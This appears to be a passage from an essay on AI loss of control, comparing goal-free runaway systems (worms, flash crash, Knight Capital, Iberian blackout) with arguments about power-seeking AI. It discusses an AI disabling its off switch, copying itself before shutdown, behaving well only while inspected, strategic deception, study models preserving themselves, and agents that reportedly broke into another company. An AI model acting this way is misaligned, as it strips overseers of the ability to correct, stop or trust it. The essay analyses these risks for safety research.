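Every fire is autonomous, and a large one can create some of its own weather. Its heat drives air upwards, which draws in wind near the ground, and moisture in the rising smoke can condense into a storm cloud. KNAU (2026) published a photograph of such a cloud above the Dragon Bravo Fire on July 29, when the fire had passed 94,000 acres. Winds from these clouds can push a fire in directions not expected from the regional forecast. This is another feedback loop, and it makes a fire harder to predict without giving it a goal.

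If crews reinforced one side of their line, the wind would carry as many embers towards it as before, whereas an opponent who noticed would try the other side. Crews can also clear a line miles ahead without the fire changing course to avoid it. They still have to allow for changes in wind, humidity and fuel, but not for countermeasures, which is a large part of why firebreaks are an attractive model for containing AI.

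Even so, a fire can get through a gap without searching for it. Thousands of embers may go out on roads, bare soil and wet ground, but a single one in dry grass can start a new fire. A fire that burns along the whole length of a line reaches every weak point in it. An intelligent opponent could find the same gap with far fewer attempts, but either could get past crews with one unguarded stretch.

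## Have people lost control of software, markets and power grids that wanted nothing?

People have lost control of computer networks, stock markets and power grids within minutes or hours, even though people designed them and no machine was trying to cause harm. Engineers have connected thousands of machines in these systems, and the machines can react to one another faster than a person can read a warning.

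### Two worms

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found that he wanted to show how weak computer network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention or getting in the way of normal work.

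Morris meant the worm to avoid reinfecting most computers, because several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm. But he worried that other programmers would find a way to block it, so he let it sometimes copy itself onto a computer that already had it. He underestimated how often this would happen. He also expected copies to disappear when someone shut a computer down, typically every week or two, but new copies arrived much faster than that. Computers across the country crashed or froze.

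The Morris worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). The FBI's *The Morris Worm* estimates that 60,000 computers were connected to the internet at the time, so this was about a tenth of them. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

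A worm called Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, finding vulnerable computers by trying addresses at random. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Suppose defenders could contain either worm if they acted before it reached 1,000 computers. Starting from one computer, that is about ten doublings, so they would have about six hours to stop Code Red and about 85 seconds to stop Slammer.

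Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was filling the networks it needed, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because it began after the worm had reached almost every computer it could infect. Administrators' real chance to stop Slammer was in the roughly six months before the outbreak, when a patch from Microsoft was already available.

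The worm had no instructions to damage anything. Its traffic alone disrupted airline flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines and the terminals of emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, according to the team's journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003).

Morris lost control of a program he had written. It is less clear whether Slammer's author lost control, since nobody has established who wrote it or what they wanted. Administrators clearly lost control of their own networks, which stopped working.

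### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

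Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm, to protect itself against a further fall, a fund manager started using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track an index of 500 large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

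High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much at any time. They bought contracts from the program and passed them back and forth among themselves. The regulators found that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but together ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

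A simple model shows how such a loop could run away. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, counting the first sale. These trades then lead the program to sell *k* times as many contracts in the next minute, where

*k* = 0.09 × *m*

If *m* is 5, *k* is 0.45 and the effect soon dies out, but if *m* is 12, *k* is 1.08 and the selling causes more and more selling. The real market was more complicated, but the program had the same weakness because it couldn't distinguish a new buyer from two computers trading the same contract.

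By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that investors who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase them had bought only about 50,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these amounts were 13 and 10 times the level of the previous three days.

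Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after large price moves, in case the data was wrong or their losses grew too large. Each pause protected the firm but took a potential buyer out of the market. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, the market had become so thin that the sale of just 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

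This triggered one of the exchange's own safeguards, and at 2:45:28 trading stopped for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause (IFM, 2011). Some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose by more than 40 points. This pause, which applied to everyone at once, helped to end the crash that the firms' separate pauses had made worse.

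Individual shares took longer to recover. So few traders were left that some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 pm most prices were back to sensible levels, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still disagree about how much automated traders contributed to the crash. The regulators thought the large sale set it off and the trading firms' reactions made it worse. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues found in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, which suggests that they did not start the crash. They may still have made it worse, because trading that is harmless in a calm market can do damage when few people are buying.

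In 2015, American prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had contributed to the crash. They charged him with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders, and he pleaded guilty the next year. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the data in 2017 and judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found the regulators' explanation more consistent with the evidence.

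The sale can't be the whole explanation, though. FOW reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, after prices had turned. When trading resumed, it still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold on the way down. The market absorbed them while prices rose, mainly because buyers had returned.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its software on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how it happened.

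Knight was updating the system that sent its orders to the market. A technician copied the new program to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still had a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not tested the feature again. The new program used the same signal that had once switched this feature on. When orders with the signal reached the eighth server, the old feature started trading and kept going after it had bought or sold enough shares.

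In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It eventually lost over $460 million.

This was hardly a runaway process, since the trades did not cause further trades. It was closer to Wiener's bottle factory, because the system was running at high speed and nobody could find how to turn it off. Knight's staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account also held trades from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. Their monitoring system also lagged when trading was heavy. At the average rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second, but passing the limit didn't stop the orders.

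Knight's staff then made things worse by misdiagnosing the problem. They suspected the new program and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This reactivated the old feature on those servers too, and more orders triggered it. An operator who misunderstands a fast process can do more harm by acting than by waiting. The problem at Chernobyl was different, because the shutdown system itself briefly strengthened the reaction.

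Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and it began losing money. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about an error involving the old feature. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. A simple automatic stop would have helped more than faster staff, and Knight already had one for some of its other trading.

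### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, a blackout cut power to 60 million people in Spain and Portugal within about half a minute, according to Pacheco (2025), in *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal*. It happened because the voltage had become too high. A panel of 49 experts under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its findings eleven months later. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

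In a grid that runs on alternating current, some of the power flows back and forth without doing any work. Engineers call this *reactive power*. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines supply it when they carry little electricity, so the voltage tends to rise. Power plants can absorb some of it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors.

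The trouble began around noon, before the cascade, when power and voltage on the Spanish grid swung up and down in two episodes. The operators followed an agreed procedure and damped the swings, but their changes also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives most of the sequence that followed, and the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives the time of the final collapse.

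| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
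| 12:33:30 | The voltage on the peninsula reached zero |

Protective devices disconnect power plants when the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. But a disconnected plant stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage on the grid rises and more plants reach their limits. Modern Power Systems describes a chain reaction in which every disconnection contributed to a further rise. The first two large losses of generation were 19 seconds apart, but the third came one second later.

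This resembles what the trading firms did in 2010. Each device protected one plant from a danger that other devices had increased by protecting theirs. If only one plant had been in trouble, disconnecting it would have been right.

Several features of the Spanish grid made a cascade more likely. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, while Portugal's limit was 420. Power Magazine reports that Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so there was little or no margin between the highest allowed voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and some conventional plants did less to control the voltage than they should have.

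The operators also had equipment that could have helped. At 12:32 they had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. They had disconnected some of the rest during the earlier swings, when the voltage was too low. Someone had to decide to reconnect those reactors and then switch them by hand, and there wasn't time.

The last automatic defence was designed for power shortages. When power plants fail, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency drops, so automatic systems cut off some customers to restore the balance. These systems worked in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because cutting off customers doesn't lower a high voltage. Some of the equipment they switched off had also been absorbing reactive power, which helps keep voltage down.

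The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that the plants whose loss triggered the incident had disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. ENTSO-E's panel agreed that many protective settings broke the rules or did not suit the system, but it also pointed to the small margin and the manual shunt reactors, and concluded that there was no single cause. According to another article in Modern Power Systems, the panel said in its earlier factual report that it did not know why most of the plants in the third group had disconnected.

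### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of accidents like these in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators couldn't understand at the time. He argued that two properties make some systems prone to such accidents.

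One property is *complex interaction*, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that the people in charge can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop and think. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down the rest. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts affect each other in simple ways that its operators can foresee. Perrow called serious accidents "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, not that they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

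He also thought that such systems make conflicting demands on their managers, which an organisation can't fully meet. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who can use their own judgment, but tight coupling calls for strict procedures that everyone follows at once.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin doubted this. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian power company, all of which ran dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents. In their view, these *high-reliability organisations* prevented accidents through constant training, backups and close attention to small errors. The organisations also switched between the two styles of management that Perrow thought incompatible. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

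Slammer doesn't fit Perrow's account well, because it wasn't complex, just too fast. The 2010 crash fits much better, because nobody could have seen at 2:40 how the sell program, the traders' computers and the firms' separate pauses would combine. The five-second pause helped by loosening the coupling, which under Perrow's theory is a better kind of remedy than adding precautions to each part.

The blackout fits too, at least in its final minute. ENTSO-E's panel referred to "complex interactions", and the automatic systems that cut off customers show how a safety device can fail in an emergency its designers didn't plan for. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable. The Iberian grid looks less predictable, perhaps because so many wind farms, solar plants and household panels now respond differently to the voltage.

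Knight is the case that best supports the Berkeley group's view. The SEC said that a second person checking the update could have averted the event. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems might also send wrong orders. Spain also had warnings. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that plants had often disconnected as a result. A high-reliability organisation is supposed to treat such events as near misses.

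People may still be unable to prevent every accident of this kind. After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find a check that would have stopped it, but Perrow argues that a complex system has too many possible accidents for anyone to check for them all. That makes his theory hard to refute, because any accident seems to support it, and a system that hasn't had one may still have one later. The Berkeley group's evidence has a different weakness, because the group chose organisations that had already done well.

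Four disasters are too few to show how often such systems fail, but they suggest that the Berkeley group's methods work best before a failure starts. During the last 14 seconds in Spain, or the first ten minutes of Slammer, even an excellent team could have done little except rely on what it had already automated.

### The people behind the machines

One objection is that these cases don't show that people can lose control of things without goals, because people with goals wrote or ran all of these systems. Morris wanted his worm to spread, the fund manager wanted to sell, Knight wanted to win customers, and the owners of power plants wanted to protect their equipment.

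Their agency explains why the systems existed and why they were so fast, since traders profit from speed. It also explains some of the missing safeguards. ENTSO-E's panel noted that conventional plants in Spain faced no economic consequence if they absorbed less reactive power than they should. Morris's intentions even explain why his worm ran out of control. It filled up computers because of a feature he had included to stop people from blocking it, and that feature remained in the program after he had changed his mind.

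But none of these people wanted the disaster that followed. Morris wanted nobody to notice his worm, the fund manager would have preferred a higher price, and a plant that disconnects earns nothing. The court that upheld Morris's conviction held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into other people's computers, but not that he meant to stop anyone from using them. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. As with Samuel's argument about who is responsible for a machine's output, Morris's intentions helped settle who should be punished but gave him no power to stop the worm.

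People's goals also had little effect during the fastest part of these events. By 12:33:16 in Spain, people had already chosen every setting that mattered. If a lightning strike had disconnected the first plants, the later disconnections would have followed in the same way. The two Amazon sellers' prices would have risen just as high if both sellers had forgotten their programs existed.

The objection is stronger for the 2010 crash. People made some of the decisions to stop buying, based on what they expected others to do. A market contains agents in a way that a grid or a chain reaction doesn't. If Sarao contributed, he did so by deliberately deceiving other traders. But nobody planned the crash, and the agents in the market also helped to end it. The pause worked because people and programs looking for bargains returned as buyers.

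### Why they all stopped

All of these events ended, though not always because people regained control. Slammer stopped spreading because hardly any vulnerable computers were left to infect. The blackout stopped spreading when the lines to France and Morocco disconnected, which isolated Spain and Portugal but protected the rest of Europe from significant disturbance. In both cases the process had already done most of the damage it could do. People removed the Morris worm and stopped Knight's orders, while an automatic safeguard halted the E-mini's fall.

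Recovery took much longer than the failure. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* says that restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. Knight's software stopped after 45 minutes, but the company never regained its independence and merged with a competitor the next year.

Still, none of these systems resisted repair in any lasting way. A patched computer stayed safe from Slammer because the worm had only one way in and couldn't find another. Spanish engineers could restore the grid one part at a time without expecting the parts still without power to interfere. Morris's worm came closest to resisting, but only with defences he had planned beforehand, and it couldn't produce new ones once programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere had worked out how to deal with those.

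## What is the case that loss of control requires agency?

People have lost control of fires, reactors, computer worms and power grids, none of which had goals. Many researchers who worry about AI accept this and still think that agency is what makes AI dangerous. They argue that a process that can't detect attempts to stop it can't work around them. They also point out that runaway processes eventually stop on their own, and that a process without goals is unlikely to overcome everything that protects humanity as a whole. Some would add that an accident shouldn't count as losing control if nobody else takes control.

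### Resistance without a plan

People usually regain control of a process that has no agency. Their first attempt may fail, but what they learn from it stays true. After Chernobyl, for example, the Soviet authorities changed how their reactors used control rods, and the uranium could not adapt to the change. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes this point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't "trying" to spread.

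A system with a model of its controllers could anticipate an inspection and behave well until the inspectors leave, or anticipate a shutdown and copy itself elsewhere first. Carlsmith calls this relationship adversarial, in contrast to the passive damage from a plane crash or a meltdown. On this view, people who lose control of a process that lacks agency will probably regain it if they have enough time.

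But a process can resist people without having any model of them. In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues published an experiment with *E. coli* bacteria in a dish 120 centimetres long. The ends of the dish contained no antibiotic, and each strip further in contained more, up to about a thousand times the dose that would normally stop the bacteria. The bacteria spread to the edge of the first treated strip and stopped there until a mutant appeared that could survive in it. Its descendants then filled the strip until they reached the next one. In about ten days, bacteria were growing in the middle of the dish, where the dose was highest.

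The drug killed the bacteria it worked on and left the others room to multiply, so each dose made the population better able to survive the next. This is resistance in a practical sense, because attempts to control the process made it harder to control. Outside the laboratory, drug resistance killed an estimated 1.27 million people in 2019, according to a 2022 study in *The Lancet*. The estimate counts only people who would have lived if their infections had not been drug-resistant.

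Selection is still a weaker opponent than a planner, because it needs survivors at every step. When Baym's team left out the intermediate strips, the bacteria couldn't get into the highest dose. Doctors use the same weakness when they give several drugs at once. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist drug A, and one in 100 million happens to resist drug B. An infection of a billion bacteria will contain about ten that survive A, so A alone fails. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, the chance that even one bacterium survives both drugs is about

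10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. A planner that had met only drug A could work out that B was coming and prepare for it. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to dangerous AI than nuclear waste is, but says that they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. So a process doesn't need agency to resist people, although agency would let it resist measures that nobody has tried yet.

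### Burning out before the end

The Slammer worm stopped spreading when it ran out of computers to infect, and fires stop when they run out of fuel. A process with no goals can't look for more fuel or defend what it has. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has. It won't try to keep that power when people step in.

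Because epidemics burn out, even a very contagious disease can leave some people uninfected. The disease in the earlier example, which each patient would pass to two people, misses about 20% of the population. If each patient would infect five, it misses about 0.7%. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, about 1.6 billion people out of eight billion would survive in the first case and about 56 million in the second.

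Those figures are reassuring only about extinction. Billions of people are still dead after the process stops, and nobody can reverse that.

Burning out doesn't always prevent extinction either. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of 501 species, 90 of them probably extinct. Critics questioned how the team reached those numbers, but few researchers doubt that the fungus is a serious threat. A disease that depends on one species usually fades as its victims become scarce, but this fungus also lives on species that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting the last members of a species that doesn't.

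Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people are causing a mass extinction without intending to. This is weaker evidence than the fungus, because people have goals, even if extinction isn't one of them. The tendency of runaway processes to burn out protects people best when the process depends on what it destroys and does its damage slowly enough for them to recover. It protects them much less when the process can keep going on something else.

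### Getting past every obstacle

The case for agency is strongest for the worst outcomes. People live on every continent, keep reserves and backups, and react when something starts killing them. A process would have to overcome many different obstacles to disempower all of them, and one without goals is unlikely to do that by chance.

Suppose there are 20 separate obstacles, and each attempt to get past one has a 50% chance of success. A process that gets a single attempt at each obstacle has about a one in a million chance (0.5²⁰) of getting past all 20. A planner that can try five different approaches at each obstacle has about a 97% chance of getting past any one of them, and about a 53% chance of getting past all 20.

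This arithmetic exaggerates the planner's advantage in two ways. First, a process can try again without planning. Baym's bacteria also had many attempts at each strip and kept whatever progress they made. Second, the obstacles may not be independent. If 20 defences all rely on the same software, a blind process needs to succeed by chance only once to get past all of them.

Carlsmith sets three conditions for the kind of planner he has in mind. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is good enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, such as what would happen if it tried to stop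 them from turning it off.

Forest fires and thermostats fail the planning condition. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request fails too, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own. The Go program AlphaGo meets the condition but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He got this by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps happen. He gave a 65% chance that the systems become feasible, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, and 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He gave a 65% chance that some of them seek power in very harmful ways, 40% that this grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, and 95% that this disempowerment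 is an existential catastrophe. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

He stresses that these numbers are guesses, and they cover only disasters caused by AI that seeks power. He argues that if AI systems don't seek power, it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a problem before it threatened humanity's existence, though he doesn't claim that nothing else can go badly wrong.

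One reply is that people can supply the planning. Suppose a government has a model that hacks better than any human but has no objectives and no understanding of its own position. Officials choose the targets, decide when to attack and when to hide, and change the plan when the defenders respond. The software meets only one of Carlsmith's three conditions, but together with the officials it meets them all. They could do this as soon as the software was capable enough, even if no one had built a machine that plans for itself.

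As long as the officials can stop the attack, this is misuse, and they haven't lost control. Their victims can't stop it, but they haven't lost control either because they never had it, just as the residents of a bombed city never controlled the bombers. The officials lose control if the software does something they can't stop.

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, chose the target and got much of the damage they wanted. But the worm spread far outside the plant, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. It did little harm on most of them because its makers had programmed it to act only on particular industrial equipment.

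So a machine without agency can help cause a planned catastrophe, but the example still contains an agent, so it doesn't refute the claim that something has to steer a catastrophe. That claim is much less relevant to smaller disasters. The cascade in Spain faced few obstacles, and nobody had to steer it.

### Why a planner might seek power

Being able to work around people doesn't give a machine a reason to do it. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in *Scientific American* that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and led some to compete for rank. AI systems haven't been through it, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to develop such drives. They said that intelligence is a means of reaching a goal, and that the people who build the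 machine supply the goal.

Many people on the other side accept nearly all of this. Bengio also traces the survival instinct to evolution, but he disagrees about what follows from having other goals. An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and controlling the surroundings help with almost any goal, so a capable planner may pursue them even though nobody asked it to.

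Stuart Russell put this to LeCun in an online debate the same year, with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose fetching it is worth V points, there is a chance *p* that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot loses *c* points if it disables the switch. It can expect (1 − *p*)V points if it leaves the switch alone and V − *c* if it disables it. So it scores better by disabling the switch whenever

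*p*V > *c*

With V = 10, *p* = 0.1 and no penalty, the robot's expected score is 9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it. It therefore prefers to disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

LeCun replied that competent designers could add terms to the objective if a machine behaved badly. In the example, a penalty of 2 points is enough to protect the switch. But if the same robot gets an errand worth 100 points, the expected loss from being switched off rises to 10, and the penalty no longer works. Designers could raise the penalty if the robot let them, but a robot that understands what they are doing may work out that changing its objective would lower its score on the present one, which gives it a reason to prevent the change.

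The general idea also has mathematical support. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent keeps a range of options open, which is one way to define seeking power. But real systems are not optimal, and developers don't pick reward functions at random.

Language models may also acquire human drives more directly, because they learn from text written by people, whose drives evolved. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model which learns to continue such text learns to imitate people with goals, including people who would lie to protect themselves. If so, a system could resist a shutdown without calculating that staying on would help it complete its task.

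Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire for power. The coffee robot disables its off switch because it has an objective, plans ahead and includes the switch in its plans. If developers build systems like that, instrumental goals are a serious reason to expect trouble, but this doesn't show that other systems will stay under control.

### How good is the evidence?

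Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies to see how well experiments support the picture of AI as an agent that seeks power. They took eight properties from published accounts of how such an agent might escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. For each, three of them rated whether the experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

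| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
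| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get what it is after | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Their overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible", which again is a grade for the evidence. Strategic deception has the broadest support and kept at least this grade under stricter scoring. The verdict on situational awareness is the least stable, ranging from "highly implausible" under stricter scoring to "weakly plausible" under more lenient scoring. This is partly because a model that recognises a test may simply have seen it in its training data.

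No study gave strong evidence that its results would carry over to real use. In one experiment on self-preservation, researchers placed 16 models in invented crises where they faced shutdown. Models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios let them keep pursuing their goals only by taking a harmful action, so they may just have been solving the problem in front of them. More realistic tests of the most dangerous properties could themselves be dangerous, so researchers may never be able to run them responsibly.

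The review can't show whether loss of control requires agency, because it takes its properties from accounts that already assume an agent. It accepts that people could also lose control of an unpredictable AI with no goals, but does not cover that possibility.

### Is it only an accident?

Someone who accepts all these replies could still object to the term. When a government loses control of a city, a rebel army or a gang usually gains it. If nobody gains control, "accident" or "malfunction" seems to describe the event well enough. Keeping "loss of control" for cases with a rival could also help people choose the right precautions. Backups and wider margins protect against accidents, but an opponent can study the backups and look for a way around them.

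Ordinary usage counts against the claim that loss of control requires agency, since drivers can lose control of cars on ice without anything else taking control. Official usage mostly does too, since neither the EU's definition nor the International AI Safety Report's passive kind of loss requires another agent to take control.

Even Uuk and colleagues, who study AI as a rival, don't include a rival in their definition of loss of control. They start from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes. Under *explicit* control, a system follows orders literally. Under *implicit* control, it interprets them with common sense. Under *intention-based* control, it works out what people probably want, and under *delegated* control, it does what it thinks they would approve of without waiting to be told. Yampolskiy notes that explicit control can never be complete,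 since no system can fully obey the order "Disobey me". Uuk and colleagues say that developers have lost control when implicit or intention-based control fails, so that the developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

Redefining "loss of control" so that it always requires a rival would make the conclusion true by definition, and it wouldn't help anyone deal with an overheating reactor. The distinction between losing control to a rival and losing it in other ways is still worth keeping, and Uuk and colleagues already call the narrower case "loss of control from power-seeking AI".

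### Scientist AI

If agency is the main source of danger, developers could try to build very capable AI without it. Bengio and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name *Scientist AI*. They identify three parts of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would address most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action is to give the probability that an answer to a question is true.

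The proposed system has a *world model*, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine*, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight.

Suppose two theories about a chemical process fit the data equally well, but the second takes one more bit to write down. The shorter theory gets a weight of two-thirds and the longer one a third. If the shorter theory implies no risk of an explosion and the longer one implies a 30% risk, the system should report a 10% risk. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would report zero.

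Such a system is meant to help scientists with research and to serve as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

A system that makes predictions might still learn to influence events. If developers rewarded it whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to predict a run on a bank because the prediction would cause one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out by training the system on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. They also want to label most text in that data as something a person claimed, so that the system learns to explain people's goals and lies instead of copying them.

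They prove that under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their reasoning resembles the arithmetic of the 20 obstacles. To cause a disaster that takes many coordinated steps, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and the training doesn't reward those that do. The proof therefore applies only to harms that are very unlikely to happen by chance. They also haven't built the whole system, and they give requirements for labelling the data but no finished method.

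The proof also leaves out honest mistakes. A predictor with only the test results and batch records that T2's owners had might have predicted, without having a goal or concealing anything, that their last batch would be safe. The reactor would still have exploded.

Misuse is another exception, and so is turning the system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The user might not realise that this creates an agent. They suggest having another copy of Scientist AI check questions and answers and withhold any that look too dangerous, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent checks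 and limits on what the whole system can do.

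## Are today's AI agents really agents, and does it matter for control?

Companies already build what they call AI agents with roughly the same loop that would turn Scientist AI into an agent. A language model on its own only produces text. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a program that repeatedly prompts the model for a next action, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt, sometimes thousands of times. Whether the model and the program together are an agent depends on how the word is defined. Many more people began to argue about this after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company.

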